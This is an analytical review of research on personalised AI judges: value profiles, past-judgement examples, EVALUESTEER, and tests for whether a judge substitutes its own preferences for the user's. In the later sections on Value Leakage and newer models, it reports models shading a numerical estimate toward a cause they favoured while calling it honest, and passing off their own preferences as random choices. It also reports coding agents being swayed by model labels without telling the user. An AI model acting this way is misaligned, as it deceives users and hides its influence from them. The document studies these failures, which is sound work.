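Writing a profile for every user may be unnecessary. Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 of their profiles for the set of two, four or eight that would best predict everyone's ratings if each person were given the best-fitting profile in the set. They then assigned each new person the profile from that set that best predicted the ratings that person had already given.

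On OpinionQA and DICES, just two shared profiles kept more than half of the usable information. Eight kept 77% and 93%, more than people's own profiles did (74% and 71%). Shared profiles probably did better because the encoder sometimes makes errors, and the search discards shared profiles that predict badly but doesn't check personal ones. Sharing worked less well on the hate speech data and ValuePrism, where eight profiles kept 46% and 23%.

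The groups also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. On DICES, two profiles did better than sorting people by country. One describes a person who tolerates offensive language, and the other a person who reacts strongly to hostility. When the team used four profiles, the resulting groups cut across age, gender, race and education almost evenly, which helps to explain why demographic facts were useless there. On OpinionQA, by contrast, the groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, though the encoder had received no information about ideology. (The paper's appendix prints the toxicity profiles again under OpinionQA, apparently by mistake, so readers can't inspect the political ones in full.)

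### What the profile study left untested

A profile is only useful to a judge if its wording affects the verdict in a sensible way. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings, and asked it to match each profile to its ratings. In one example, the item was "Choosing not to get a vaccine", and one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty. Gemini matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, with 50% expected by chance. This is encouraging, but no human readers took part, and Gemini had written the profiles itself.

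The decoders' probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that ratings they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. These probabilities would be a more trustworthy confidence filter than a judge's stated certainty. But calibration was worse for decoders that hadn't been trained on the dataset in question, and most developers who put a profile in a judge's prompt do no such training.

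The paper leaves open how a decoder handles conflicting values within a profile. The woman's profile could include both the view that children owe their parents care and the view that adults should choose their own path. Both might be true of her, but they favour different answers to her question, and the profile doesn't rank them. The paper also leaves open how much a profile depends on which ratings the encoder receives and how many, and whether some people are harder to describe than others.

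The encoder can also infer the wrong values from accurate ratings, a risk Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the woman has approved of advice to visit one's parents every week and disapproved of advice to take a job abroad. The encoder could infer that she values family duty, or that she dislikes risk. Either would explain her ratings, but only family duty helps with a question about sharing care among siblings.

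Sorensen and colleagues also didn't ask people whether their profiles described them well. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did ask this about values that a language model inferred from casual chats. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, texted a chatbot for about a month and filled in a questionnaire on the same 19 values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used. A language model then used the chat logs to answer the questionnaire on each person's behalf. It matched the person's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one from their own answers and 5 preferred the model's. Some of those five had misread questions or tended to pick the middle of the scale.

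The model's errors were systematic. It overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition, which would be the wrong direction for the woman in the example. It also treated silence about a value as indifference to it. One participant rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. *Value Faces* (2026) reports the same problem with Gemma 3 27B, which often confused a value that a chat didn't show with one that the writer rejected. Its prompt needed an added warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A developer who has an encoder write profiles from a narrow set of ratings should probably add the same warning.

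### Showing the judge past judgements

A developer can also put the person's past judgements in the judge's prompt instead of a description of their values. Some evidence from outside AI evaluation supports this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how a specific annotator would label a text, for instance whether a remark was sarcastic. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that language models could do this effectively from examples of the annotator's earlier labels.

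He and colleagues tested the idea on AI responses with a method they call PersonaJudge. They had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In one task, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other, the more harmless one. They could also answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators (ten people did both), who each judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgements. The judge received between one and eight examples from 40 of a person's judgements and had to predict the other 60.

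The judge makes each prediction in up to two rounds. In the first, it decides whether the person would have any preference. If not, the verdict is "neutral". Otherwise, it decides in a second round which response the person would prefer. Each round has its own examples, and those in the second round only include cases where the person chose a side. (For two people who hardly ever chose "neutral" on helpfulness, the team skipped the first round.)

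The separate first round exists because judges rarely choose "neutral" without prompting. Even with two rounds, judges given no examples chose "neutral" in at most 4% of cases, while people chose it in 44% of cases on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness. Giving the judges examples raised their rate to between 10% and 20%.

### Reasons helped and interface logs did not

The examples came in four kinds: the person's verdict alone, the verdict with interface logs, the verdict with spoken reasons, and the verdict with both. The logs recorded clicks, scrolling and pauses. To collect the reasons, the team showed annotators a replay of their own session and asked them to explain how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each response and why they chose as they did.

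The table shows the accuracy for each kind, averaged over four judge models and four settings for the number of examples. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would score 33.3%.

| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (baseline) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
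| Verdicts, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The most accurate setting that He and colleagues recommend gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with spoken reasons. This raised the model's accuracy from a baseline of 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness, which still left it wrong in more than 40% of cases on both.

Spoken reasons probably help because they state the person's criteria in a form that a language model can use. If someone prefers the shorter of two answers, she may dislike long answers or disapprove of advice in the longer one. The comment "it lectured me" would show that the advice was the problem. Reasons had a statistically clear benefit over verdicts alone on helpfulness but not on harmlessness.

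It is less obvious why logs would do harm rather than have no effect. He and colleagues suggest that the link between someone's clicks and their opinion is indirect and varies from person to person. A long pause could mean that someone was thinking carefully or had taken a phone call. The logs were also very raw, with cursor coordinates and timestamps for every event, and the team notes that a summary such as total reading time might work better.

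Average accuracy on harmlessness rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four, and barely changed with more. The choice of model made little difference, but all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) date from 2024 and 2025. Models from late 2026 are far more capable and might learn more from the same examples, so these accuracies should not be taken as an upper limit.

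### Did the judge learn about the person?

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the judge has learned what someone values. On the harmlessness task, judges without examples matched one annotator only 12% of the time on average, almost certainly because the annotator usually chose "neutral" and the judges almost never did. With four examples, accuracy rose to 77.5%. The judge could have achieved much of that gain by learning to choose "neutral" more often, without learning what the annotator considers harmful.

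He and colleagues checked for this by swapping in examples from other annotators. Averaged over all settings, predictions were 2.8 points better on harmlessness and 4.4 points better on helpfulness with a person's own examples than with other people's. Other people's examples would also teach a judge to say "neutral", so this is good evidence that some of the gain comes from information about the particular person. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but it grew to 4 points with eight, as you would expect if the judge was picking up a pattern. On helpfulness, the advantage was already 4 points with one example and hardly grew with more.

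A tougher comparison is a rule that ignores the responses and always guesses the person's most frequent verdict. Averaged over all settings, PersonaJudge did 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and it was not significantly better on either task. The choice of examples may partly explain this. When the judge received more than one example, the team balanced the first round between "neutral" and other verdicts, so the judge could not learn how often the person stays neutral. The recommended setting beat the rule by roughly 8 or 9 points on each task, but He and colleagues chose it from 64 settings using the same judgements they scored it on. After correction for the number of settings, only three showed a significant gain over the baseline on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

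The team puts more weight on cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the same pair, but the swapped examples are better evidence. A judge that always predicted the majority would get every case of disagreement wrong. PersonaJudge got 37% of them right on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness, only slightly more than the 33% expected from random guessing among three verdicts. It was also more likely to depart from the majority when the annotator did, but any judge might do that, since an annotator can only be outvoted on a pair that divided people.

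### People who are hard to simulate

Averaged over all settings, accuracy for individual people ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. People who often chose "neutral" were harder to predict. The correlation between their share of neutral verdicts and the judge's accuracy was −0.89 on helpfulness but only −0.27 on harmlessness. Some of this is because the judges tended not to choose "neutral". PersonaJudge identified 36% of people's neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness, but more than half of their other verdicts.

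People who often disagreed with other annotators were harder to predict, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. Their more frequent use of "neutral" did not fully explain this. After He and colleagues accounted for it, the correlations were −0.58 on harmlessness and −0.43 on helpfulness, the latter just short of statistical significance. So the method works best for the people who need a personalised judge least, because the developer could have guessed their judgements from everyone else's.

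Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73), but how easy they were to predict was only weakly correlated across the tasks (0.18). With only ten people, neither figure is very reliable, but the weak correlation suggests that being easy to predict may not be a fixed trait, and that a developer should check a judge's accuracy separately for each kind of question, even for the same user.

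### Choosing between a profile and past judgements

Past judgements can reveal things that people wouldn't think to put in a profile. If the woman keeps choosing short, warm answers over long, formal ones, eight examples may show that preference and how much she values brevity relative to other qualities. A profile about God, family and work would miss this. But the examples have to be relevant. If all eight are about recipes, the judge learns nothing about her sense of duty, whereas a line in a profile can apply to questions she has never judged. Consistent with this, Sorensen and colleagues found that past ratings of the same kind of item predicted new ones somewhat better than a profile did.

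The time needed to collect the material varies widely. The questionnaire that Yun and colleagues used takes about 20 minutes. In He and colleagues' study, a verdict took just under a minute, and the spoken reasons added about five minutes. The 40 judgements from which the team drew its examples would therefore take a little under 40 minutes for verdicts alone and about four hours with reasons. Few chatbot users would agree to that. A service that already stores its users' ratings could have an encoder write profiles without taking any of their time, but it would be guessing their values, possibly without their knowledge, which Sorensen and colleagues name as a privacy risk.

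A profile is easier to correct than past judgements. The woman could read hers, cross out "dislikes risk" and write "family comes first". She could also read her past judgements and delete any she regrets, but she couldn't tell from them what the judge had concluded. Spoken reasons are harder to correct than a profile but easier than past judgements, because she can check whether they still express her view.

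People may still not correct a profile they can read, though. The participant who cared about his country's security had answered 5 out of 6 a few weeks earlier. Yet when he saw the model's low score and its explanation that he didn't think about the subject much, he accepted it, saying "this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues attribute this to the fluency of the explanation, and they saw the same reaction in several other participants. A developer who asks users to approve an inferred profile might therefore do better to have them state their values before they see it.

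## Testing whether the judge falls back on its own preferences

A judge can receive a good profile and still not use it. Suppose the woman's profile contains the line "puts duty to parents before personal ambition", but the judge picks Answer B, which advises her to protect her career. The judge may have misread an answer or missed the line in a long profile. It may also have graded by its own preferences instead of hers, which is called substitution. Substitution does more lasting damage than random mistakes because it favours the same side every time, so it keeps failing the same people however many verdicts a developer collects. Random mistakes affect everyone about equally and tend to cancel out over many verdicts.

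### How a test can detect substitution

A developer can tell whether a judge is falling back on its own preferences from a pattern of verdicts, but not from a single wrong one. The developer first runs the judge on pairs of answers without any profile, as a baseline, to see which answers it favours by default and how strongly. The developer then gives the judge the same pairs with opposite profiles, and measures its accuracy separately for profiles that agree with its default preferences and profiles that oppose them.

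In an invented example, a judge follows the profile half the time. Otherwise, it ignores the profile and picks the side it prefers 80% of the time. When the profile agrees with its preference, the judge is right in 50% + (50% × 80%) = 90% of cases. When the profile opposes its preference, it is right in 50% + (50% × 20%) = 60% of cases. A second judge also follows the profile half the time, but otherwise picks either side with equal probability.

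| Invented judge | Profile agrees with leaning | Profile opposes leaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back on its favourite side | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Falls back on a coin toss | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The averages are identical, so a developer who reported only those couldn't tell the judges apart. The average also depends on which users are in the test. If 80% of them shared the biased judge's leaning, that judge would score 84% and look like the better one.

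The calculation also works in reverse. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the judge follows the profile, and *b* the share of the remaining cases in which it picks its favourite side. Its accuracy on agreeing profiles, *A*, and on opposing profiles, *O*, is then

$$A = f + (1-f)\,b, \qquad O = f + (1-f)(1-b),$$

which gives

$$f = A + O - 1, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A-O}{2(1-f)}.$$

With accuracies of 90% and 60%, *f* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, as expected. The no-profile baseline tests whether substitution explains the gap between the two accuracies. If it does, the judge should also pick its favourite side about 80% of the time when it has no profile. If the judge picks both sides equally often, the gap must have another cause, such as vaguer wording in the opposing profiles.

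Comparing the two verdicts on each pair shows how often a judge picks the same side twice, and which side it picks. If the verdicts are independent, the biased judge gets both right for 54 pairs in 100, picks its favourite side both times for 36, picks the other side both times for 6 and gets both wrong for 4. The coin-tossing judge also often picks the same side twice, but does so about equally for each side (roughly 19 pairs each). A judge may also pick the same answer twice because it is better written, so the two sides need to be of similar quality overall.

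Small tests will miss moderate substitution. With 100 verdicts of each kind, the 30-point gap in the example has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would be easy to detect. The developer would need roughly 600 verdicts of each kind for a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error.

Agreement between a user and the judge also has to be established separately for each question. A religious woman may share the judge's view of immigration but reject its view of family duty, so labeling each user as agreeing or disagreeing with the judge overall would mix the cases the test is meant to compare.

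A judge might substitute its own preferences for the profile's because it read the line about duty and overruled it, or because it found nothing relevant in the profile. To find out which, the developer can add a relevant-only condition, in which the judge sees only the parts of the profile that bear on the question. If the gap between agreeing and opposing profiles disappears in this condition, the judge can follow values it doesn't share and mainly needs a shorter profile. A shorter profile won't help if the gap remains.

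### What balance can and cannot do

Opposite profiles prevent a judge from earning a good score through substitution alone. A judge that always picked its favourite side would score 100% on agreeing profiles and 0% on opposing ones, for an average of 50%, which is chance. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised writing style, proves a more general result of this kind. It links users' attributes to principles that responses should follow, using coefficients with random signs. The reward for a response *y* is

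$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y),$$

where $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for how strongly the response expresses principle *j*, and $p_{u,j}$ is how much user *u* wants that principle, with negative values for users who want the opposite. Because the signs are random, each $p_{u,j}$ averages zero. A system that ignores the user therefore has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. If the judge loves long answers, this helps the system with some users and hurts it equally with others.

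The judge's bias helps some people and hurts others, so it cancels out in the average. This protects a comparison between systems, but the bias still affects individual users.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to test whether a model's own values influence its answers against the user's wishes. They change one prompt detail that shouldn't affect the answer and compare the results. They warn that if the answers stay the same, the model may have no preference between the outcomes. Likewise, a judge's equal accuracy on agreeing and opposing profiles is reassuring only if its no-profile baseline shows a clear leaning on those questions.

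A judge's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether its own views affected the verdict. In one task that Betley and colleagues used, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have and mentioned a bet that would send money to a bad cause if the estimate was above 40 million, and to a good cause otherwise. The summarised reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and moved down to 36 million, but described the figure as honest. A Qwen model given a similar bet wrote openly that it should aim for the good cause. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) applies this kind of check to automated judges. It attaches irrelevant labels to responses, such as the author's supposed gender, and tests whether the verdict shifts and whether the judge's reasoning cites the label as a reason.

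### How EVALUESTEER works

Ghate and colleagues published EVALUESTEER in October 2025, and it has most of what a test for substitution needs. They used ten questions from the World Values Survey to place respondents on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to quality of life and having a say. Of the survey's respondents, 41% fell in the traditional-survival quadrant, 29% in secular-self-expression, 17% in secular-survival and 13% in traditional-self-expression.

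The team then identified 18 combinations of values, such as "Religious + Materialist", and for each one chose the real respondent whose answers varied the most. They paired each of these value profiles with each of 16 style profiles, which made 288 simulated users. The style profiles cover every combination of long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

The team took its questions from prompts that people had written for PRISM, matching them to 24 survey statements. GPT-4o wrote two opposing answers to each prompt, and the team had these rewritten in the different styles. Each combination of user, question and type of style difference had six pairs of answers. In four pairs, the answers took different stances, with the styles matching or differing, and the correct answer was the one closer to the user's values. In the other two, the answers took the same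 stance, and the correct answer was the one in the user's preferred style. Multiplying 288 users by 24 questions, 4 types of style difference and 6 pairs gives the 165,888 comparisons.

The team tested the judge under eleven prompting conditions. In one, the judge saw no profile. In two, it saw a profile with only values or only style preferences. In three, it saw both, with instructions to put values first, instructions to put style first, or no instructions about priority. The other five repeated the conditions that included a profile, with an added instruction to reason in writing before choosing.

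The six judges were four prompted models (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two trained reward models from the Skywork series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen.

### What the judges preferred without a profile

All six judges leaned secular and moderately towards self-expression. They had similar preferences on God, national pride and authority, and favoured answers that put quality of life ahead of security. Their preferences differed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted, so a developer can't assume that two judges will lean the same way on these topics.

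Most of them also favoured longer, colder and harder-to-read answers. Gemini was an exception on length and clearly preferred short ones.

The team had balanced the dataset and expected judges without a profile to score about 50%. They report that the best judge scored 42% without a profile and about 75% with a full one. At 42%, the judge's default choice was wrong for these users more often than it was right. Substituting its own preferences for theirs could therefore have caused many wrong choices, and the judge must have used the profile to some extent to improve that much.

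### Accuracy with the full profile

The table shows accuracy when judges saw the full value profile along with the style preferences.

| Judge | No stated priority | Values first | Values first, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.4% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
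| Skywork (Qwen) | 62.7% | 62.0% | Not tested |
| Skywork (Llama) | 57.1% | 56.2% | Not tested |

(These figures are for pairs that vary in length. Accuracy was about three points lower for pairs that vary in warmth. The published results for confidence and reading difficulty match those for length almost to the second decimal, which may be a reporting error.)

These figures combine all six kinds of pair, a third of which test only style. A score of 75% could mean 90% on style and 67.5% on values, or 60% on style and 82.5% on values. The difference matters a lot to the woman, who wants to know whether the judge takes her sense of duty into account.

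Ghate and colleagues compare the best result with the accuracy of over 99% in the relevant-only condition, and take the 25-point gap as evidence that judges miss the relevant lines in a long profile. That reading is reasonable, but the comparison supports it less strongly than the gap suggests, because the team kept a question and its answers only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time in the relevant-only condition. This guaranteed near-perfect accuracy for GPT-4.1, which isn't one of the six judges. None of the eleven prompting conditions gives the judges only the relevant lines, so the paper doesn't show how well Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would have done with just those lines. Some of the gap may be a difference between a strong model and weaker ones.

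The filter also removed any material that GPT-4.1 found difficult, and the answers are synthetic. The team's annotators accepted 98.6% of the sample they checked, so the answers express the intended values, but real responses often express a value less clearly or mix several together. The team regards the results as an upper limit on how well these judges would do in practice.

### When written reasoning helped

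When values came first, written reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by about 6 points and Qwen's by about 2. It made little difference to Gemini and lowered Llama's accuracy by about 5 points. Gemini ran with its built-in thinking switched off and a limit of 800 tokens, which may have cut its reasoning short. Ghate and colleagues suggest that Llama may have been too weak to recognise the relevant values. If so, writing more just gave it more chances to make mistakes.

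In one of two published examples of GPT-4.1-Mini's judgments, a user who says that God is not important in their life asks whether to believe in God. Without reasoning, the judge picked the answer that affirmed faith. With reasoning, it cited the line about God and picked the answer that gave more space to secular ways of life. Its error without reasoning went against its own secular leaning, so it can't have been substituting its own preferences for the user's. The user had also said that religious faith is important to teach children, which may have misled the judge.

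The other example is about abortion. Without reasoning, the judge picked the answer that defended a right to choose, which was wrong for this traditional user. That error could be substitution. With reasoning, it picked the correct answer, but it never cited the user's own view of abortion. It guessed from the user's attitudes to religion in the home, working mothers and homosexual neighbours. A judge has to work this way with a persona, but the same guess would have been wrong for a user with the same attitudes who supports abortion rights.

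### Style over values

Ghate and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's style preferences. When the prompt gave neither priority, the six judges favoured the answer in the user's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, or roughly 66% to 34%. The gap was largest for the Skywork model built on Qwen, at 47 points.

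Both preferences belong to the user, so the judges aren't substituting their own. Their preference for long answers can't explain the result either, because half of the simulated users wanted short ones. The result also isn't clearly a mistake. The woman preferred the short, kind answer to the dutiful one, and a judge that knew her taste in writing would have been right to count it. The problem is that the judges decide how much weight to give each preference without reporting it.

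The judges may favour style partly because a profile has about 200 lines on values and only four on style, which makes the style preferences easier to find. The team tested this by cutting the value profile to four lines, at least one of them relevant, and the judges still favoured style. But style was also much easier to see in the answers than stance. The instructions for rewriting asked for "maximum contrast", and the long versions averaged 218 words against 49 for the short ones. The stances were implicit. For example, both answers about God call belief a personal matter and differ mainly in what they dwell on. The judges might show a smaller preference for style, or none, on a benchmark with blunter stances and subtler styles.

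A trade-off rule telling the judges to put values first had little effect. Without written reasoning, it changed their accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, as the table shows. GPT-4.1-Mini gained about 3 points from the rule when it also reasoned in writing. A developer who adds such a rule to the prompt should therefore check that it changes the verdicts.

### How much of the error is substitution?

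The judges leaned secular and often failed to follow the profile, but their leaning does not appear to be the main cause of those failures. If it were, they should have done much worse for traditional users, yet accuracy was only 1 to 2 points higher for secular users. For GPT-4.1-Mini, with values first and written reasoning, accuracy averaged 74.4% for the two secular groups and 72.8% for the two traditional ones.

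If secular users always agreed with the judge and traditional users never did, the equations above would give an *f* of 0.47 and a *b* of about 0.52. The judge would have followed the profile about half the time and otherwise chosen almost at random. Nearly all of its error would then come from failing to find or apply the relevant value.

But the groups are a poor guide to whether users agree with the judge. They are based on a respondent's overall position on the map, the team deliberately chose people with varied answers, and 14 of the 24 questions are not among the ten that define the map. Suppose, as an invented example, that secular users side with the judge on 60% of questions and traditional users on 40%. The difference between the groups would then be only a fifth of the true gap between profiles that agree with the judge and profiles that oppose it. The pairs that test only style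 shrink the difference further, by a third, so a 1.6-point difference between groups would correspond to a substantial true gap of 12 points.

Results from the Skywork model built on Qwen suggest that the groups may separate people even less than that. Without a profile, the model scored about 45% for each of the four groups, so its default choices suited secular users no better than traditional ones. Comparing those groups could hardly detect substitution in this judge, even if there were a lot of it.

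EVALUESTEER shows that judges have leanings and that they follow long profiles badly, but it doesn't establish that the leanings cause the errors. Failure to find the relevant value in the profile is probably the larger problem, given the small difference between groups and the gains from written reasoning in GPT-4.1-Mini. The two problems can also work together, because a judge that misses the relevant line may fall back on its own leanings. Ghate and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could settle much of this by checking, for each question, whether the judge makes more errors when the user's view differs from its default choice.

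### What newer models do

The judges tested in EVALUESTEER are now well behind the best models, and the most direct evidence on newer judges comes from a different kind of test. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) gave judges a conversation history, a new request and a response. The judge had to decide whether the response used the user's information properly, neglected information that applied, or used information that didn't apply. In one case, the user first wanted only online options but later preferred a mix of online and in-person ones, so a response that still offered only online options was wrong.

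The benchmark has 403 such scenarios, each with one good and one faulty response. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 identified between 52% and 59% of the responses that neglected relevant information, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B identified 19%. On the subset that people also judged, people identified 94.4% of these responses and the best model identified 63.9%.

Some of these errors don't look like substitution. In 26.6% of cases, the response had neglected the user's preference, but the judges said it had used a preference that didn't apply. They noticed that something was wrong but got the direction backwards. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly, so finding the information wasn't the main difficulty. The judge also had to work out whether an old preference still held and how much it should count. That is harder than checking an answer about God against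 a line about God, which may be why the relevant lines helped so much more in EVALUESTEER. The scenarios are also about practical tasks rather than moral or religious values, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge would resist values it dislikes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that current reward models struggle to choose between two responses that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user.

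When a prompt names a single value, newer models seem able to follow it even if they don't otherwise favour it. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) instructed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to prioritise each of ten values in turn. In all 20 cases, the model expressed the chosen value most strongly, including values such as power and hedonism that the models had initially disfavoured. However, the models were expressing values in their own answers, not judging other answers, and one named value is far simpler than a 200-line profile.

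Models are more likely to fall back on their own preferences when the prompt leaves the choice open. Betley and colleagues asked models to break a tie for a user by choosing at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had rated higher in a separate conversation, and they mostly presented the choice as random. A judge that finds nothing relevant in a profile is in a similar position because it still has to pick an answer. It may well pick the one it prefers and present it as the user's choice.

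The same study had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, score text responses. A file attributed the responses to different models, though a single model had written them all. Both agents gave higher scores to responses labelled as coming from a more capable model. Claude Code also scored responses labelled as Claude Opus 3 above those labelled as GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents mostly didn't tell the user that the labels had influenced them. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A developer who adds a line such as "judge by the user's values, not your own" would therefore have to repeat the test with opposite profiles to find out whether it worked.

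## Estimating how a group would judge

A developer who knows nothing about the woman's own values could still ask how women in general, or married Catholic women in their fifties, would judge the two answers about family duty. The target is then the group's average judgement, a percentage that nobody can observe directly. Amin and colleagues argue that people and models can both only estimate it, so it makes sense to compare their accuracy. A woman will not necessarily estimate how women would judge something better than a model does, because her own reaction is only one vote and therefore weak evidence of the percentage.

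### What makes an estimate wrong

Amin and colleagues divide the mean squared error of an estimate into three parts. If *k* estimates go into an average, then

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}.$$

Here μ is the bias, the amount by which the estimates are off on average. *V* is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. The last term is random error, which shrinks with more estimates. The middle term is a correlation floor, which remains because people who share a culture and read the same websites also share some mistakes. Averaging doesn't remove those shared mistakes or the bias.

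Suppose that 60% of a group find a comment toxic, and a developer asks one member. The answer is yes or no, which counts as 1 or 0, so its expected squared error is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.24.$$

If 60% of a group would say yes, the yes-or-no label of one randomly chosen member is an unbiased estimate of that share, but its variance is very large, at 0.24. Averaging the labels of independently chosen members divides the expected squared error by the number of members, which gives 0.08 for three and 0.06 for four. A model with a bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0025 typically answers 35% or 85%, depending on the direction of the bias. Both answers are badly wrong, but the model's expected squared error is only 0.25² + 0.0025 = 0.065, about the same as averaging four members' labels.

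Averaging ten runs of the model with independent random errors would reduce the error only from 0.065 to about 0.063, because nearly all of it is bias. Averaging the judgments of ten group members would give an error of 0.024.

The model's advantage also depends on disagreement within the group. If 95% of members find the comment toxic, one member's label has an expected squared error of 0.0475, and the same model would do worse than a single person.

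A person can also estimate the percentage instead of voting. Suppose these estimates have a bias of −0.15, a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.25 with one another. One estimate then has an error of 0.0625, far lower than that of one vote. But no number of these estimates would bring the error below 0.0325, and eight votes from members would have a smaller error than that.

Amin and colleagues trace bias to two kinds of mistake. A judge can have a wrong picture of who is in the group, and can make an error in turning that picture into a number. In their example, an older person estimating how Gen Z would judge the slang term "slay" may think only of the few young people they know, and may also read the word as violent. If each mistake raises the estimate by 0.1, the total bias is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the total from squaring each mistake separately and adding the results.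 If one mistake raised the estimate by 0.1 and the other lowered it by 0.1, they would cancel out.

Their hypothesis is that people's mistakes tend to push in the same direction because both come from the person's own social position, whereas a model's come from separate stages of training. This is plausible, but the experiments don't measure the two mistakes separately. The closest test compares models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For Gemma 3 12B, this training cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the bias from 0.009 to 0.098. (These bias figures are averages over many comments, so overestimates on some comments can hide underestimates on others.)

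### People and models on the same comments

Most of the human data comes from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, by Duan, Li and colleagues (2025). They selected 120 social media comments, half aimed at women and half at men, with equal numbers from the low, middle and high ranges of predicted toxicity. At least 50 women and 50 men gave their own rating of each comment. Another 258 people estimated what percentage of women, men or both would call a comment toxic. Everyone saw the same definitions of toxic language.

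Amin and colleagues gave models the same estimation task and recruited 97 non-binary people to add a third group. There is much less data for this group, with about 15 direct raters and 3.5 estimators per comment, so the percentages treated as correct for non-binary people are rough estimates. If 60% of a group find a comment toxic, a sample of 15 raters has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with under 7 for a sample of 55.

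For all three groups, a single estimate from the GPT models tested had a lower error than a single human annotation of any kind. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. The women had a small advantage in the scoring because their labels came from the same pool that defined the correct percentage.

People are not very good at this kind of estimate, which partly explains the result. Duan and colleagues found that people's estimates varied less than direct labels but were so biased that direct labels always did better for the same number of annotations. People underestimated how many would object to toxic comments and overestimated how many would object to harmless ones. They were less biased when estimating for their own gender. In Amin and colleagues' analysis, error rose most when women estimated men's judgements, and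 less when men estimated women's. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had about the same error for both groups.

Outsiders' estimates were less biased when Duan and colleagues asked for the women's and the men's percentages together. When a group is hard to recruit, one member's label might cost as much as ten outsiders' estimates, and the ten estimates were more accurate than the one label. On a limited budget, the best method combined many outsiders' estimates with one to three labels from members, which helped to correct the outsiders' bias. A similar correction should work well for a model, since its error is mostly a steady bias.

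Not every model estimates a group's judgments better than people do. Amin and colleagues tested models from 1 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, and the differences in bias were large enough to determine whether a model did better or worse than human estimators. Larger models usually did better, but some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other families. Defining the levels of toxicity in the prompt reduced the error of the GPT-OSS models, while adding three comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 worse. Averaging estimates from models of different families helped a little, but the average was often still less accurate than the best single model.

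A developer should also ask the model for the percentage directly, rather than have it vote many times and count the votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings that varied the model, task and prompt. On randomly chosen texts, stated percentages came closer to the real split among annotators in 92.5% of the comparisons. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same on three datasets about offensive or unsafe text. Stated percentages had a mean squared error between 0.037 and 0.065, depending on the method, compared with 0.075 for the best average of simulated yes-or-no verdicts.

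### Narrower and rarer groups

A model's training data probably includes a great deal of text by and about women, but much less about, say, college-educated Latina women. To see whether this matters, Amin and colleagues used a part of DICES in which more than 100 people judged the safety of each chatbot conversation. DICES has no human estimates of other people's judgements, so this test only compares models' errors across groups.

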